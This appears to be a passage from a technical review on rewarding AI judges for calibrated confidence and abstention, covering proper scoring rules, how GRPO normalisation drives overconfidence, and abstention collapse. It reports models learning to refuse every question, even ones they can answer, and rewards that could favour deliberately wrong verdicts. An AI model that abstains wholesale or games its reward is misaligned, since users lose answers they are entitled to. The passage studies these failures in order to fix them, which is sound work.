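A judge's decision to answer or abstain at a single threshold shows only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) treats this as an advantage, because a system can learn when to abstain without learning exact probabilities. It is a disadvantage if users differ on how much worse an error is than an abstention, or if the developer doesn't know this yet.

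Asking about more thresholds narrows down the judge's belief. Nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, locate it to within a tenth, and a continuous range determines it exactly. The judge can state a single confidence c instead of answering separately for each threshold, and a program can then give the verdict at every threshold up to c and abstain above it.

Let the payments at threshold t be 1 for a right verdict, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and let w(t) be the weight on that threshold. Adding up the payments gives

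Reward for a right verdict: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

Reward for a wrong verdict: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

The integrals stop at c because the program abstains at all higher thresholds and earns nothing there.

To see why honesty is the best policy, consider a judge with belief q that raises its stated confidence slightly above c. The program now also gives the verdict at thresholds just above c, and the expected reward changes at the rate

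w(c) × [q − (1 − q) × c/(1 − c)] = w(c) × (q − c)/(1 − c)

This is positive when c is below q and negative when c is above q. The judge therefore does best by stating q, and no other report does as well if every range of thresholds has some weight. For example, a judge that believes 0.60 but states 0.70 commits to a verdict at every threshold between those numbers, where it should expect to lose.

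With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals come to

Right: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

Wrong: −c²

This is exactly the joint reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues derive it differently. They set the reward at 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, then weight all thresholds t equally. The joint reward is therefore the average of all the schemes with a penalty of 1 and an abstention reward between −1 and 1. That range includes every abstention reward in the experiments of Wei and Jha and their colleagues.

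If the weight is 1 at every threshold, the score is c for a right verdict and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the hybrid reward from the earlier comparison. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use it to score finished models, and prove that reporting honest confidence is the only way to maximize the expected score. A negative score means that users with evenly spread thresholds would have done better on average by ignoring the model. All 12 models they tested scored below zero on SimpleQA's short factual questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, because it was often almost certain of wrong answers.

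Rewards built this way also give a judge no reason to be wrong on purpose. A wrong verdict with confidence 0 leads to abstention at every threshold and earns 0, while an honest verdict never has a negative expected reward. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward safe from deliberate errors is an average over thresholds of this kind, apart from a constant and a fixed bonus for being right.

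The averaged reward was much easier to train on than thresholds in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. On 100 very hard test problems, calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training for correctness alone. AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% instead of 36.1%. The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, calibration error fell from 0.82 before training but was still 0.46.

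Mohamadi and colleagues found that, on mathematics, models trained for a particular error penalty scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence, especially when the penalty was high. A judge that states its confidence honestly is more flexible, because a developer can apply any threshold to that confidence at deployment. But if the penalty for an error is known and won't change, training for it directly may be worth the loss of flexibility.

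### When "the evidence conflicts" is the right verdict

"The evidence conflicts" and "there is not enough evidence" are verdicts, unlike an abstention, and a reference label can show either verdict to be wrong. A developer who rewards all three in the same way creates two problems.

Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If the developer treats "the evidence conflicts" as a verdict and grades it against a label, a judge that is 90% sure of it has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the developer counts it as an abstention, the judge earns 0 when the finding is correct and useful, and also when the evidence clearly supports the claim and the judge failed to understand it.

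*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges use these verdicts when they should. Four judges read real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, along with evidence that annotators had collected, and chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". The standard prompt strongly encouraged "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for that verdict, told the judge not to label them "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". A plainer prompt only named and briefly explained the four options.

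| Judge | Picked a side, claims labelled conflicting | Same claims, plainer prompt | Picked a side, claims labelled insufficient | Right on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

There were 150 claims labelled conflicting but only 35 labelled insufficient, so the figures for missing evidence are much less certain.

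Paying these judges to abstain might not help much, because they can be confident when they pick a side despite conflicting evidence. On the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence generally refuted the claim but included a qualification about patients with lung disease. A panel of three older judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Across all 28 claims with conflicting evidence on which the panel picked a side, its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on one-sided claims. A confidence threshold that caught most of these errors would also have removed many correct verdicts.

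When asked directly, two of the four judges could often recognize conflicting evidence on claims where they had picked a side. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported finding both in only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The other two judges failed a check on whether the question measured recognition reliably. Conflict is easier to notice when asked about it, so the judges may not have considered it when they gave their verdicts.

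Making GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence on both sides before deciding removed 17 of its unjustified choices of a side, but added 11 false reports of conflict on one-sided claims. Much of the apparent improvement was a general shift towards answering "conflicting". A developer who rewards that verdict should therefore also measure how often the judge gives it on one-sided claims.

A correctness reward could teach a judge to pick sides. In AVeriTeC's development set, 305 of the 500 claims are labeled "refuted" and only 38 "conflicting". A judge trained on that mix would do best to answer "refutes" unless the evidence was at least eight times as likely to appear with a conflicting claim as with a refuted one. Balancing the training cases would remove this incentive, but the judge's confidence would reflect the balanced mix rather than the mix it would see in use. Xu tested models that were already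 trained and didn't vary their training, so we can't tell from the study whether rewards caused the behavior.

The labels are the study's main weakness. Two reviewers independently checked 20 claims. One marked three as truly conflicting and the other marked two, with no claim in common. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence. Rewarding a judge for matching such labels would teach it to predict how one group of annotators labels claims. If it honestly reported its uncertainty about those labels, it would state low confidence in "conflicting" even when it understood the evidence perfectly.

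## Why can a sound reward still train a judge to refuse everything or to overclaim?

A scoring rule determines which behaviour has the highest expected reward, but not whether training will reach it. The training algorithm uses only a few sampled responses per case, and it may rescale their rewards before using them. As a result, GRPO can push a judge towards certainty even under a strictly proper score. A judge that is fairly rewarded for abstaining can also end up abstaining on every case, including those it would get right.

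### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Standard GRPO takes the difference between each response's reward and the group's average, and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

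Subtracting the average does no harm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it only shrinks the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. The division matters more because it puts every group on the same scale, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.01 changes the model about as much as one whose rewards differ by 1. Developers who use right-or-wrong rewards may never notice a problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise, but that removing it helped when a reward model gave noisy, graded scores.

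### How the division breaks a proper score

Suppose a judge reports the probability that B is better, and B is better in 70% of similar cases. A single reference label scores every response in the group. If one response gives 0.70 and another gives 0.99, the 0.99 response has a Brier score that is better by 0.09 when the label is B and worse by 0.49 when the label is A. On average it does worse by 0.084, as it should under a proper scoring rule.

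*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. The bolder response, 0.99, gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training makes it more likely.

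Larger groups keep some information about size, but not enough. The next table assumes a large group in which a third of the responses give 0.60, a third 0.70 and a third 0.80. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| Stated probability | Reward minus average, B better | Reward minus average, A better | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.063 | 0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
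| 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | 0.43 |

Without the division, the honest 0.70 scores best. But the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.049 when B is better and 0.114 when A is better, so the division magnifies the gain from overclaiming more than the loss, and 0.80 scores higher than 0.70.

Training now acts as if the true probability were different. If q is the true probability that B is better, and σ_B and σ_A are the standard deviations of the rewards under each label, the shifted target is

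(q/σ_B) / (q/σ_B + (1 − q)/σ_A)

In the example, the shifted target is 0.84, and it moves again once the judge reaches it. When responses cluster around a probability m, σ_B/σ_A is close to (1 − m)/m. The odds of the shifted target are then the true odds multiplied by the judge's current stated odds. With true odds of 7 to 3, the target is always about 2.3 times the judge's current odds, so the judge's stated probability keeps rising towards certainty. The same happens more slowly with a true probability of 0.55.

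This approximation holds for any smooth, strictly proper score. By the tangent formula from earlier, the reward near p changes at a rate of (1 − p)G″(p) under one label and −pG″(p) under the other, so the curvature G″ cancels out of their ratio. Choosing the Brier score over the log score therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### What happened in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect in a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own probability of "yes". A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for each kind and received the log score as its reward. With standard GRPO, it learned to output 0.99 for every kind with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every kind below it.

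They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments to predict whether turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. They also tested two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group, and PPO compares it with a prediction from a second model.

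| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy barely differed, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the damage. But the comparison exaggerates the damage a careful developer would see. The researchers chose the training step with the best validation reward for the other three algorithms and evaluated standard GRPO at that same late step, even though its validation reward had started falling early on.

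*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. The shifted target for each outcome is proportional to that outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when it occurs. The shift can make a forecast more extreme, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another.

Their formula gives odd results for a judge with three verdicts. Suppose the honest probabilities are 0.50 for "supports", 0.30 for "refutes" and 0.20 for "conflicting". The judge gives 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 in half of its responses and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 in the other half.

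| Verdict | Honest probability | Standard deviation of rewards | Shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Refutes | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Conflicting | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The responses agree about "conflicting", so they earn nearly the same reward when that is the label, and the division magnifies the small differences between them. If an occasional response gives "conflicting" a higher probability, training will favour that response, even though "conflicting" is the least likely verdict.

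In practice, Ye and colleagues saw overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast questions from a prediction market, with and without the division. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731. With the log score as the reward, training with the division worsened this to 0.779, while training without it improved it to 0.687. With the Brier score as the reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but about half of that gap came from 121 unusable answers in the run with the division, which were scored as the worst possible forecasts. Under either reward, the share of questions on which the top forecast was right didn't differ significantly between training with and without the division.

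### How abstention takes over

A judge that may abstain during training can learn to abstain on everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With batches of 64, the model was soon abstaining on every question. Once it did, every response in a group earned 0, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

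They trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common groups containing both abstentions and answers. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and earn −1, while two abstain and earn 0. The average reward is −0.75, so after dividing by the group's standard deviation, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0, the advantages would be the same. In such a group, any reward for abstaining that is above −1 gives it the same advantage.

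A model should learn to abstain on questions it can't answer, but it may then abstain on other questions too. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues analyse how this happens and why the usual safeguard doesn't prevent it.

The safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses. Let a be the probability that the model gives a verdict, and let v be the internal score (logit) that determines a, with a starting value of v₀. A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses L. With a drift penalty of weight β, training changes v on a single case in proportion to

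a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for giving a verdict, as in Chow's rule, and the last is the drift penalty's pull back towards the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model gives a verdict half the time and 0.001 when it gives one in a thousand times. A model that has almost stopped giving verdicts therefore gets almost no push from either the reward or the drift penalty to start again.

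The drift penalty is also too small to rule out total abstention. If a model starts by answering 88% of questions, as in the paper's simulations, and ends up answering none, its divergence is ln(1/0.12) = 2.1. With typical weights of 0.001 to 0.05, the penalty is at most about 0.1 of reward per question. Measuring the divergence in the other direction would make the penalty unlimited, but developers don't normally do that.

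Che and colleagues prove that collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The same limited set of parameters controls abstention on all questions, so a change made for one affects the others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The judge with 100 cases can meet the first condition. With L = 4.5, Chow's threshold is 4.5/5.5 = 0.82, so it should decide the 60 clear cases and abstain on the 40 unclear ones, for an average reward of 0.435. But if it starts by deciding every case, it earns 0.81 − 0.19 × 4.5 = −0.045. The unclear cases then reduce its overall tendency to decide slightly more than the clear cases increase it. If it can't learn to separate them quickly enough, it may stop deciding the clear cases too. Its average reward would still rise from −0.045 towards 0, so it would appear to be improving.

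### How well do the tests support this?

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions, mixing easy and hard ones so that answering everything would lose reward. The model's first word had to be one of two, which committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

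A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse on the easy ones. These runs used RLOO, which doesn't include GRPO's division, so removing that division doesn't prevent this kind of collapse.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered, but not on all questions. All the evidence comes from one family of small models and from questions chosen to meet the first condition. The team didn't test refusals in the model's own words, which is how most judges would abstain.

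The first condition helps explain why other studies had different results. In Wei and colleagues' study, the untrained Llama model was right slightly more often than wrong, so answering earned a small positive reward on average, and the model didn't collapse. On Gao and colleagues' questions, the same model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, and it collapsed. A judge choosing between two answers is usually right more than half the time, so an error penalty of 1 should be fairly safe. Higher penalties are riskier, as are tasks with many possible verdicts.

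### How a threshold of 0.82 becomes 0.5

The division causes another problem once verdicts become rare. A group of eight may then contain one verdict and seven abstentions. If the verdict is right, it earns 1 and its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. If it is wrong, it loses 4.5 and its advantage is −2.6. The penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training favours giving a verdict whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5.

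For cases between 0.5 and 0.82, the reward favors abstaining, but the algorithm trains the judge to decide. Once verdicts are common enough for several to appear in a group, the true penalty takes effect again and makes them less common. The judge therefore settles at roughly one verdict per group, so the group size determines how often it abstains. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and in a test that trained only four parameters on top of a frozen language model. In that test, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same updates once verdicts were rare.

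### Comparing the remedies

Removing the division is the simplest change. It restored calibration in the gene experiments and improved both of Ye and colleagues' runs, and it lets the penalty have its intended effect again. But it doesn't remove the main cause of total abstention, as the RLOO runs show.

Gao and colleagues change the payment for abstaining according to the rest of the group. If no response in the group is right, abstaining earns 1. If at least one is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as an error. To avoid early collapse, they first train on a mixture in which half the questions have a plain correctness reward. Under that reward, errors and abstentions both earn 0, so groups that contain nothing else have no effect. The figures are percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the questions they trained for:

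| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Correctness only | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| Fixed payment of 0 for abstaining | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

Whether KARL is better than the fixed reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, KARL does slightly better for Llama (26 points against 23) but worse for Qwen (2 against 7). Of the extra answers Qwen gave under KARL, 57% were wrong.

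The reward itself encourages some of these extra answers. In a group of eight where the other seven all answer, abstaining is rewarded only if all seven are wrong. If each answer has an independent chance q of being right, answering is better when q exceeds (1 − q)⁷, which happens when q is above about 0.2. That threshold is too low for a judge that compares two answers. If the judge guesses afresh each time, seven guesses are all wrong less than 1% of the time, so it would learn never to abstain on the cases where it has no idea. Rewards that depend on the group can also interact with the division. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a different group-dependent reward, a bonus for varied answers, and found that the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19.

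*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining more gradually. The reward is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right, so it ranges from 1 if every attempt failed to −1 if every attempt succeeded. Answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the break-even point is still 0.5, but the incentive on either side of it is twice as strong.

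Adding this reward for abstaining directly to the training reward weakens the training signal from right answers on hard questions, where they are rare. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the reward for abstaining is 0.5, which raises the group's average reward and lowers the right answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages with a reward of 0 for abstaining, then add 1 − 2p to the advantages of the abstentions only.

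The evidence for TIAR is weak. After a single run on 656 questions, it did better than a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was almost the same. It also doesn't address the collapse that Gao and colleagues found, because it makes abstaining even more attractive in groups where every attempted answer is wrong.

Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The judge must always give a verdict and a confidence, and the developer applies a threshold to the confidence after training. They use the joint reward but recommend a weight above 1 on correctness, because with a weight of exactly 1, a judge that is always wrong and reports confidence 0 initially has no incentive to improve.

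Requiring the judge to state a confidence avoids the vanishing factor. If its confidence is 0.01 and its true chance of being right is 0.9, the expected Brier score still changes at a rate of 2 × (0.9 − 0.01) = 1.78, which pushes the confidence up strongly. In three runs with the 1.5B model, the share of questions it answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. This protection depends on the score having no flat stretches. In a simulation where all confidences below the threshold earned the same score, confidence moved to the threshold and the results got worse.

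This is the most convincing remedy for total abstention, because the judge cannot abstain while it is learning. It is less certain to produce good confidence estimates in judges that write their confidence as text. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, but a written number is sampled, so a version of the old problem can return. If a judge writes 0.95 in every response, all the numbers in a group are the same and the algorithm has nothing to compare. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that low numbers are rare before training and that examples covering the whole range help.

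### When the label is a single noisy outcome

Even an algorithm that preserves the reward has to learn from labels, and some labels are partly due to chance. Suppose again that B is better in 70% of similar cases. When the label is B, training favours every response that scores above the group's average, including one that gives B a probability of 0.99. When the label is A, training favours responses that give B a low probability. The judge learns 0.70 only if these effects balance out over many cases.

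In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7B model to estimate, at many points in each American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding it with the Brier score against the actual result made its calibration worse. They say this happened because a single result is a noisy measure of the true probability, and because training on the final number turned the model's written reasoning into incoherent arguments. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that rewarding a single outcome can lead a model to rationalize what happened.

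Singh and colleagues replaced the result with a much steadier target, the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. If the true probability is 0.7, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of 100 independent results has one of 0.046. They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, but its Brier score only matched that of a simple table of past results, as one might expect from a model trained to reproduce past win rates.

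Training can work with only one outcome per question. The gene experiments produced good calibration this way without the division. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained on about 100,000 questions, each with one yes-or-no outcome. Combining seven of their training runs gave a Brier score of 0.190, better than the scores of much larger models. Noise is therefore more of a concern when there are few similar cases to average over, or when the reward also changes the reasoning.

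The same kind of noise affects an AI judge when its reference label comes from one expert and experts disagree. If 70% of experts prefer B, one expert's label has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the share of ten experts who prefer B has a standard deviation of 0.14. Using that share as the target would help a judge in the same way that past win rates helped the football model, but it requires ten labels per case.

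## What happened when judges were trained or adjusted to report probabilities?

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and several universities, is the most direct test so far of proper scores as rewards for a judge. It also bears on how to spend a labeling budget. A developer who can afford 50,000 labels can buy ten for each of 5,000 cases or one for each of 50,000. The study got better judges from single labels, even though ten labels per case give a steadier target.

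Two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were trained to read a request with two answers and state the probability that B is better. The judge picks B if the probability is above 0.5 and A if it is below. Damani and colleagues found that a model rewarded only by the Brier score can choose an answer that is sure to be wrong and state confidence 0. These judges can't do that because they forecast a fixed event, whether B is better. The Brier score alone therefore rewards both the right verdict and honest confidence.

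One version of each judge received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the label is B and 0 otherwise. Another received the log score, with p clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999. This is the safe kind of clipping because it limits the probability rather than the score. A response without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward, which was 0 for the first version and −6.9 for the second.

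Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than people, labelled the training pairs, playing a randomly drawn persona each time. The seven personas included a safety advocate, a champion of brevity and an everyday user, who had four times the weight of any other. The "disagreement" that the judges learned to predict is therefore variation in one model's answers when its instructions change.

### Results for Gemma-2-9B

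The test used 1,000 other pairs with ten Gemini labels each. "Error against the split" is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of the ten labels that preferred B.

| Method | Agreement with majority | Error against the split | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 77.7% | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| Untrained, stated after reasoning | 78.9% | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.145 |
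| Untrained, share of 10 votes | 78.5% | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Untrained, share of 30 votes | 79.2% | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| Untrained, probability of writing "A" or "B" | 80.7% | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| The same, temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| The same, contextual calibration | 77.5% | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.173 |
| The same, batch calibration | 81.0% | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.141 |
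| Imitation of ten-label shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 82.1% | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Log reward | 85.5% | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.117 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one constant, chosen using labelled cases. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and the verdict stays the same. Contextual and batch calibration try to remove a general bias toward one answer letter. Contextual calibration estimates this bias from an empty input, and batch calibration estimates it from the average over many cases.

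The Brier reward produced the highest agreement, but its ECE was no better than that of the untrained judge that reasoned first, and temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE. Training helped Qwen more. The Brier reward gave an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.153 for temperature scaling and 0.169 for the untrained judge that reasoned first, and agreement rose from 72% to 86%.

ECE is a poor measure here, though, because Li and colleagues trained the judges to predict the split among labels but measured ECE against the majority, which makes an honest forecast of a split look underconfident. They also left out ties, where 0.5 would have been exactly right. Squared error against the split is a fairer measure, and it was 0.076 with the Brier reward and 0.084 with temperature scaling. An error of 0.076 is still large, since its square root is 0.28, which means the judge might typically say 0.9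 when about six in ten labels preferred B. Chance variation in ten labels explains at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

The Brier reward beat the log reward for both models. Li and colleagues suggest that the log score's heavy penalties made training unstable. But the advantage almost disappeared on 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three human experts. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the expert majority 73.2% of the time and the log-trained one 73.6%. For Qwen, the figures were 73.0% and 71.6%. The team reports no calibration results for these human labels.

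It is hard to tell whether the Brier score caused the gain in agreement. Training exposed the judges to tens of thousands of Gemini's preferences, so a plain correctness reward might have raised agreement just as much. Li and colleagues didn't train a judge with that reward for comparison. The same doubt applies to position bias. After Brier training, Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders 90% of the time, up from 64%, but the training data contained every pair in both orders, which could reduce position bias under any reward.

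The comparison of labelling budgets is cleaner. In an extra run, the team trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. This judge did better than the untrained one but worse than the copy trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each, so seeing a wider variety of pairs helped more than having a more reliable target for each pair.

### Which version of GRPO?

Li and colleagues cite the original version of GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and don't mention removing the division. If they kept it, it would have pushed the stated probabilities towards 0 and 1 under both rewards. Their results don't show whether this happened, because an ECE of 0.088 could come from this overconfidence or from the apparent underconfidence of a judge that predicts splits correctly.

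Some later teams chose not to divide by the standard deviation. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) rates two answers and picks the better one. It receives a reward of 4 for the right choice and loses reward as its ratings move away from the reference ratings. In 78% of groups, every response picked the same answer, so only the rating penalties differed. Dividing by the standard deviation would have magnified these small differences, so the developers only subtracted the average. However, their "calibration" term applies to the size of the ratings, and the judge does not output a probability that its choice is right.

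### Ratings that clustered at the midpoint

A judge trained on a log score can also end up reporting the middle of the scale. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B at the chip company Cerebras to check pairs of solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The verifier explains its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The reward converts each rating v to a probability,

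p = 0.1 + 0.08v

and adds up the log scores for the two solutions. The conversion keeps p between 0.1 and 0.9, so no single rating can lose more than 2.3.

This compresses the whole scale instead of just clipping its ends. A verifier that estimates a 70% chance that a solution is right maximizes its reward with a rating of 7.5, which corresponds to p = 0.7. At 80% the best rating is 8.75, and at 90% or more it is 10. A user who reads 7.5 as "75%" will therefore be slightly misled even if the verifier is honest. The formula above recovers the intended probability, except at the ends of the scale.

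The first stage of training used only mathematics. When the team added programming problems in the second stage, the verifier's responses ran out of space, its outputs became less varied, and its ratings gathered around 5. The team made four changes:

- They doubled the maximum length from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments).
- They doubled the batch size from 256 to 512.
- They added a small bonus for varied outputs.
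- They removed the hardest problems.

Training then continued for 120 steps. Because the team made these changes together, nobody can tell which mattered. Garg and colleagues think the verifier had trouble solving hard problems in the space it had. If so, 5 may have been an honest rating, because a verifier that runs out of space before finding an error hasn't established whether the solution is right. More space could help it do that, but removing the hardest problems only removes the cases where a 5 was appropriate.

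The trained verifier rated right and wrong solutions further apart than the untrained model, which had rated almost everything highly. This is evidence that it discriminates better, but not that solutions rated 8 are right as often as the rating implies. When other models used the verifier's feedback to write a final answer, their accuracy on two mathematics competitions changed by between −1 and +6 percentage points. Each competition has 30 problems, so six points is about two problems.

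### Correcting the confidence after training

Developers can also leave the judge alone and train a small addition to estimate its confidence. Radharapu and colleagues used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model at the last token of its response. They chose the weights to minimize the Brier score for whether the verdict was right. They trained the probes on part of PPE, a collection of about 23,000 comparisons, then tested them on the rest of it and on two unfamiliar sets. These are the average ECEs for six judges, three of them from the J1 family:

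| Test set | Stated confidence | Share of 10 votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, answers with a known correct one | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar, hard) | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar, easy) | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probe did worst on RewardBench because it was too cautious for such easy cases. Radharapu and colleagues argue that being too cautious is better than being too confident in medicine or law, where a wrong verdict does more harm than an unnecessary check. That is reasonable, but a developer with easy cases would have people check many good verdicts for no benefit.

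The probe's lower ECE on JudgeBench came mostly from correcting the general level of confidence. The probe was only slightly better than stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.62 across the six judges, compared with 0.60. In this respect it resembles the judge in the 100-case example that always reported 0.81.

Temperature scaling has a similar limit, since with two options it never changes which verdicts rank as more certain. It also needs a meaningful probability to start from. Li and colleagues applied temperature scaling to judges that chose a letter immediately. When a judge reasons first, the probability of its final word is a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct. In Radharapu and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, that probability had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance level, for four of the six judges.

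Running a probe takes about a tenth as much computation as ten votes. But probes require access to the model's internals and a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong, and a developer who retrains the judge may have to retrain the probe too.

### A calibrated judge as a training reward

A judge that is calibrated on a fixed test may become unreliable when another model trains against it, because that model's answers keep changing. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their 26-billion-parameter judge read a mathematics problem and a solution, then gave a probability that the final answer was correct, without writing any text. They asked about each solution twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and averaged the results.

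They then corrected the probability p with two constants:

log-odds of corrected probability = 1.036 × log-odds of p − 0.556

Log-odds means ln(p/(1 − p)). The first constant is close to 1, so the correction is almost entirely a downward shift. A raw 0.5 becomes 0.36, and a raw 0.9 becomes 0.85. The researchers chose the constants using 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models, then kept them fixed.

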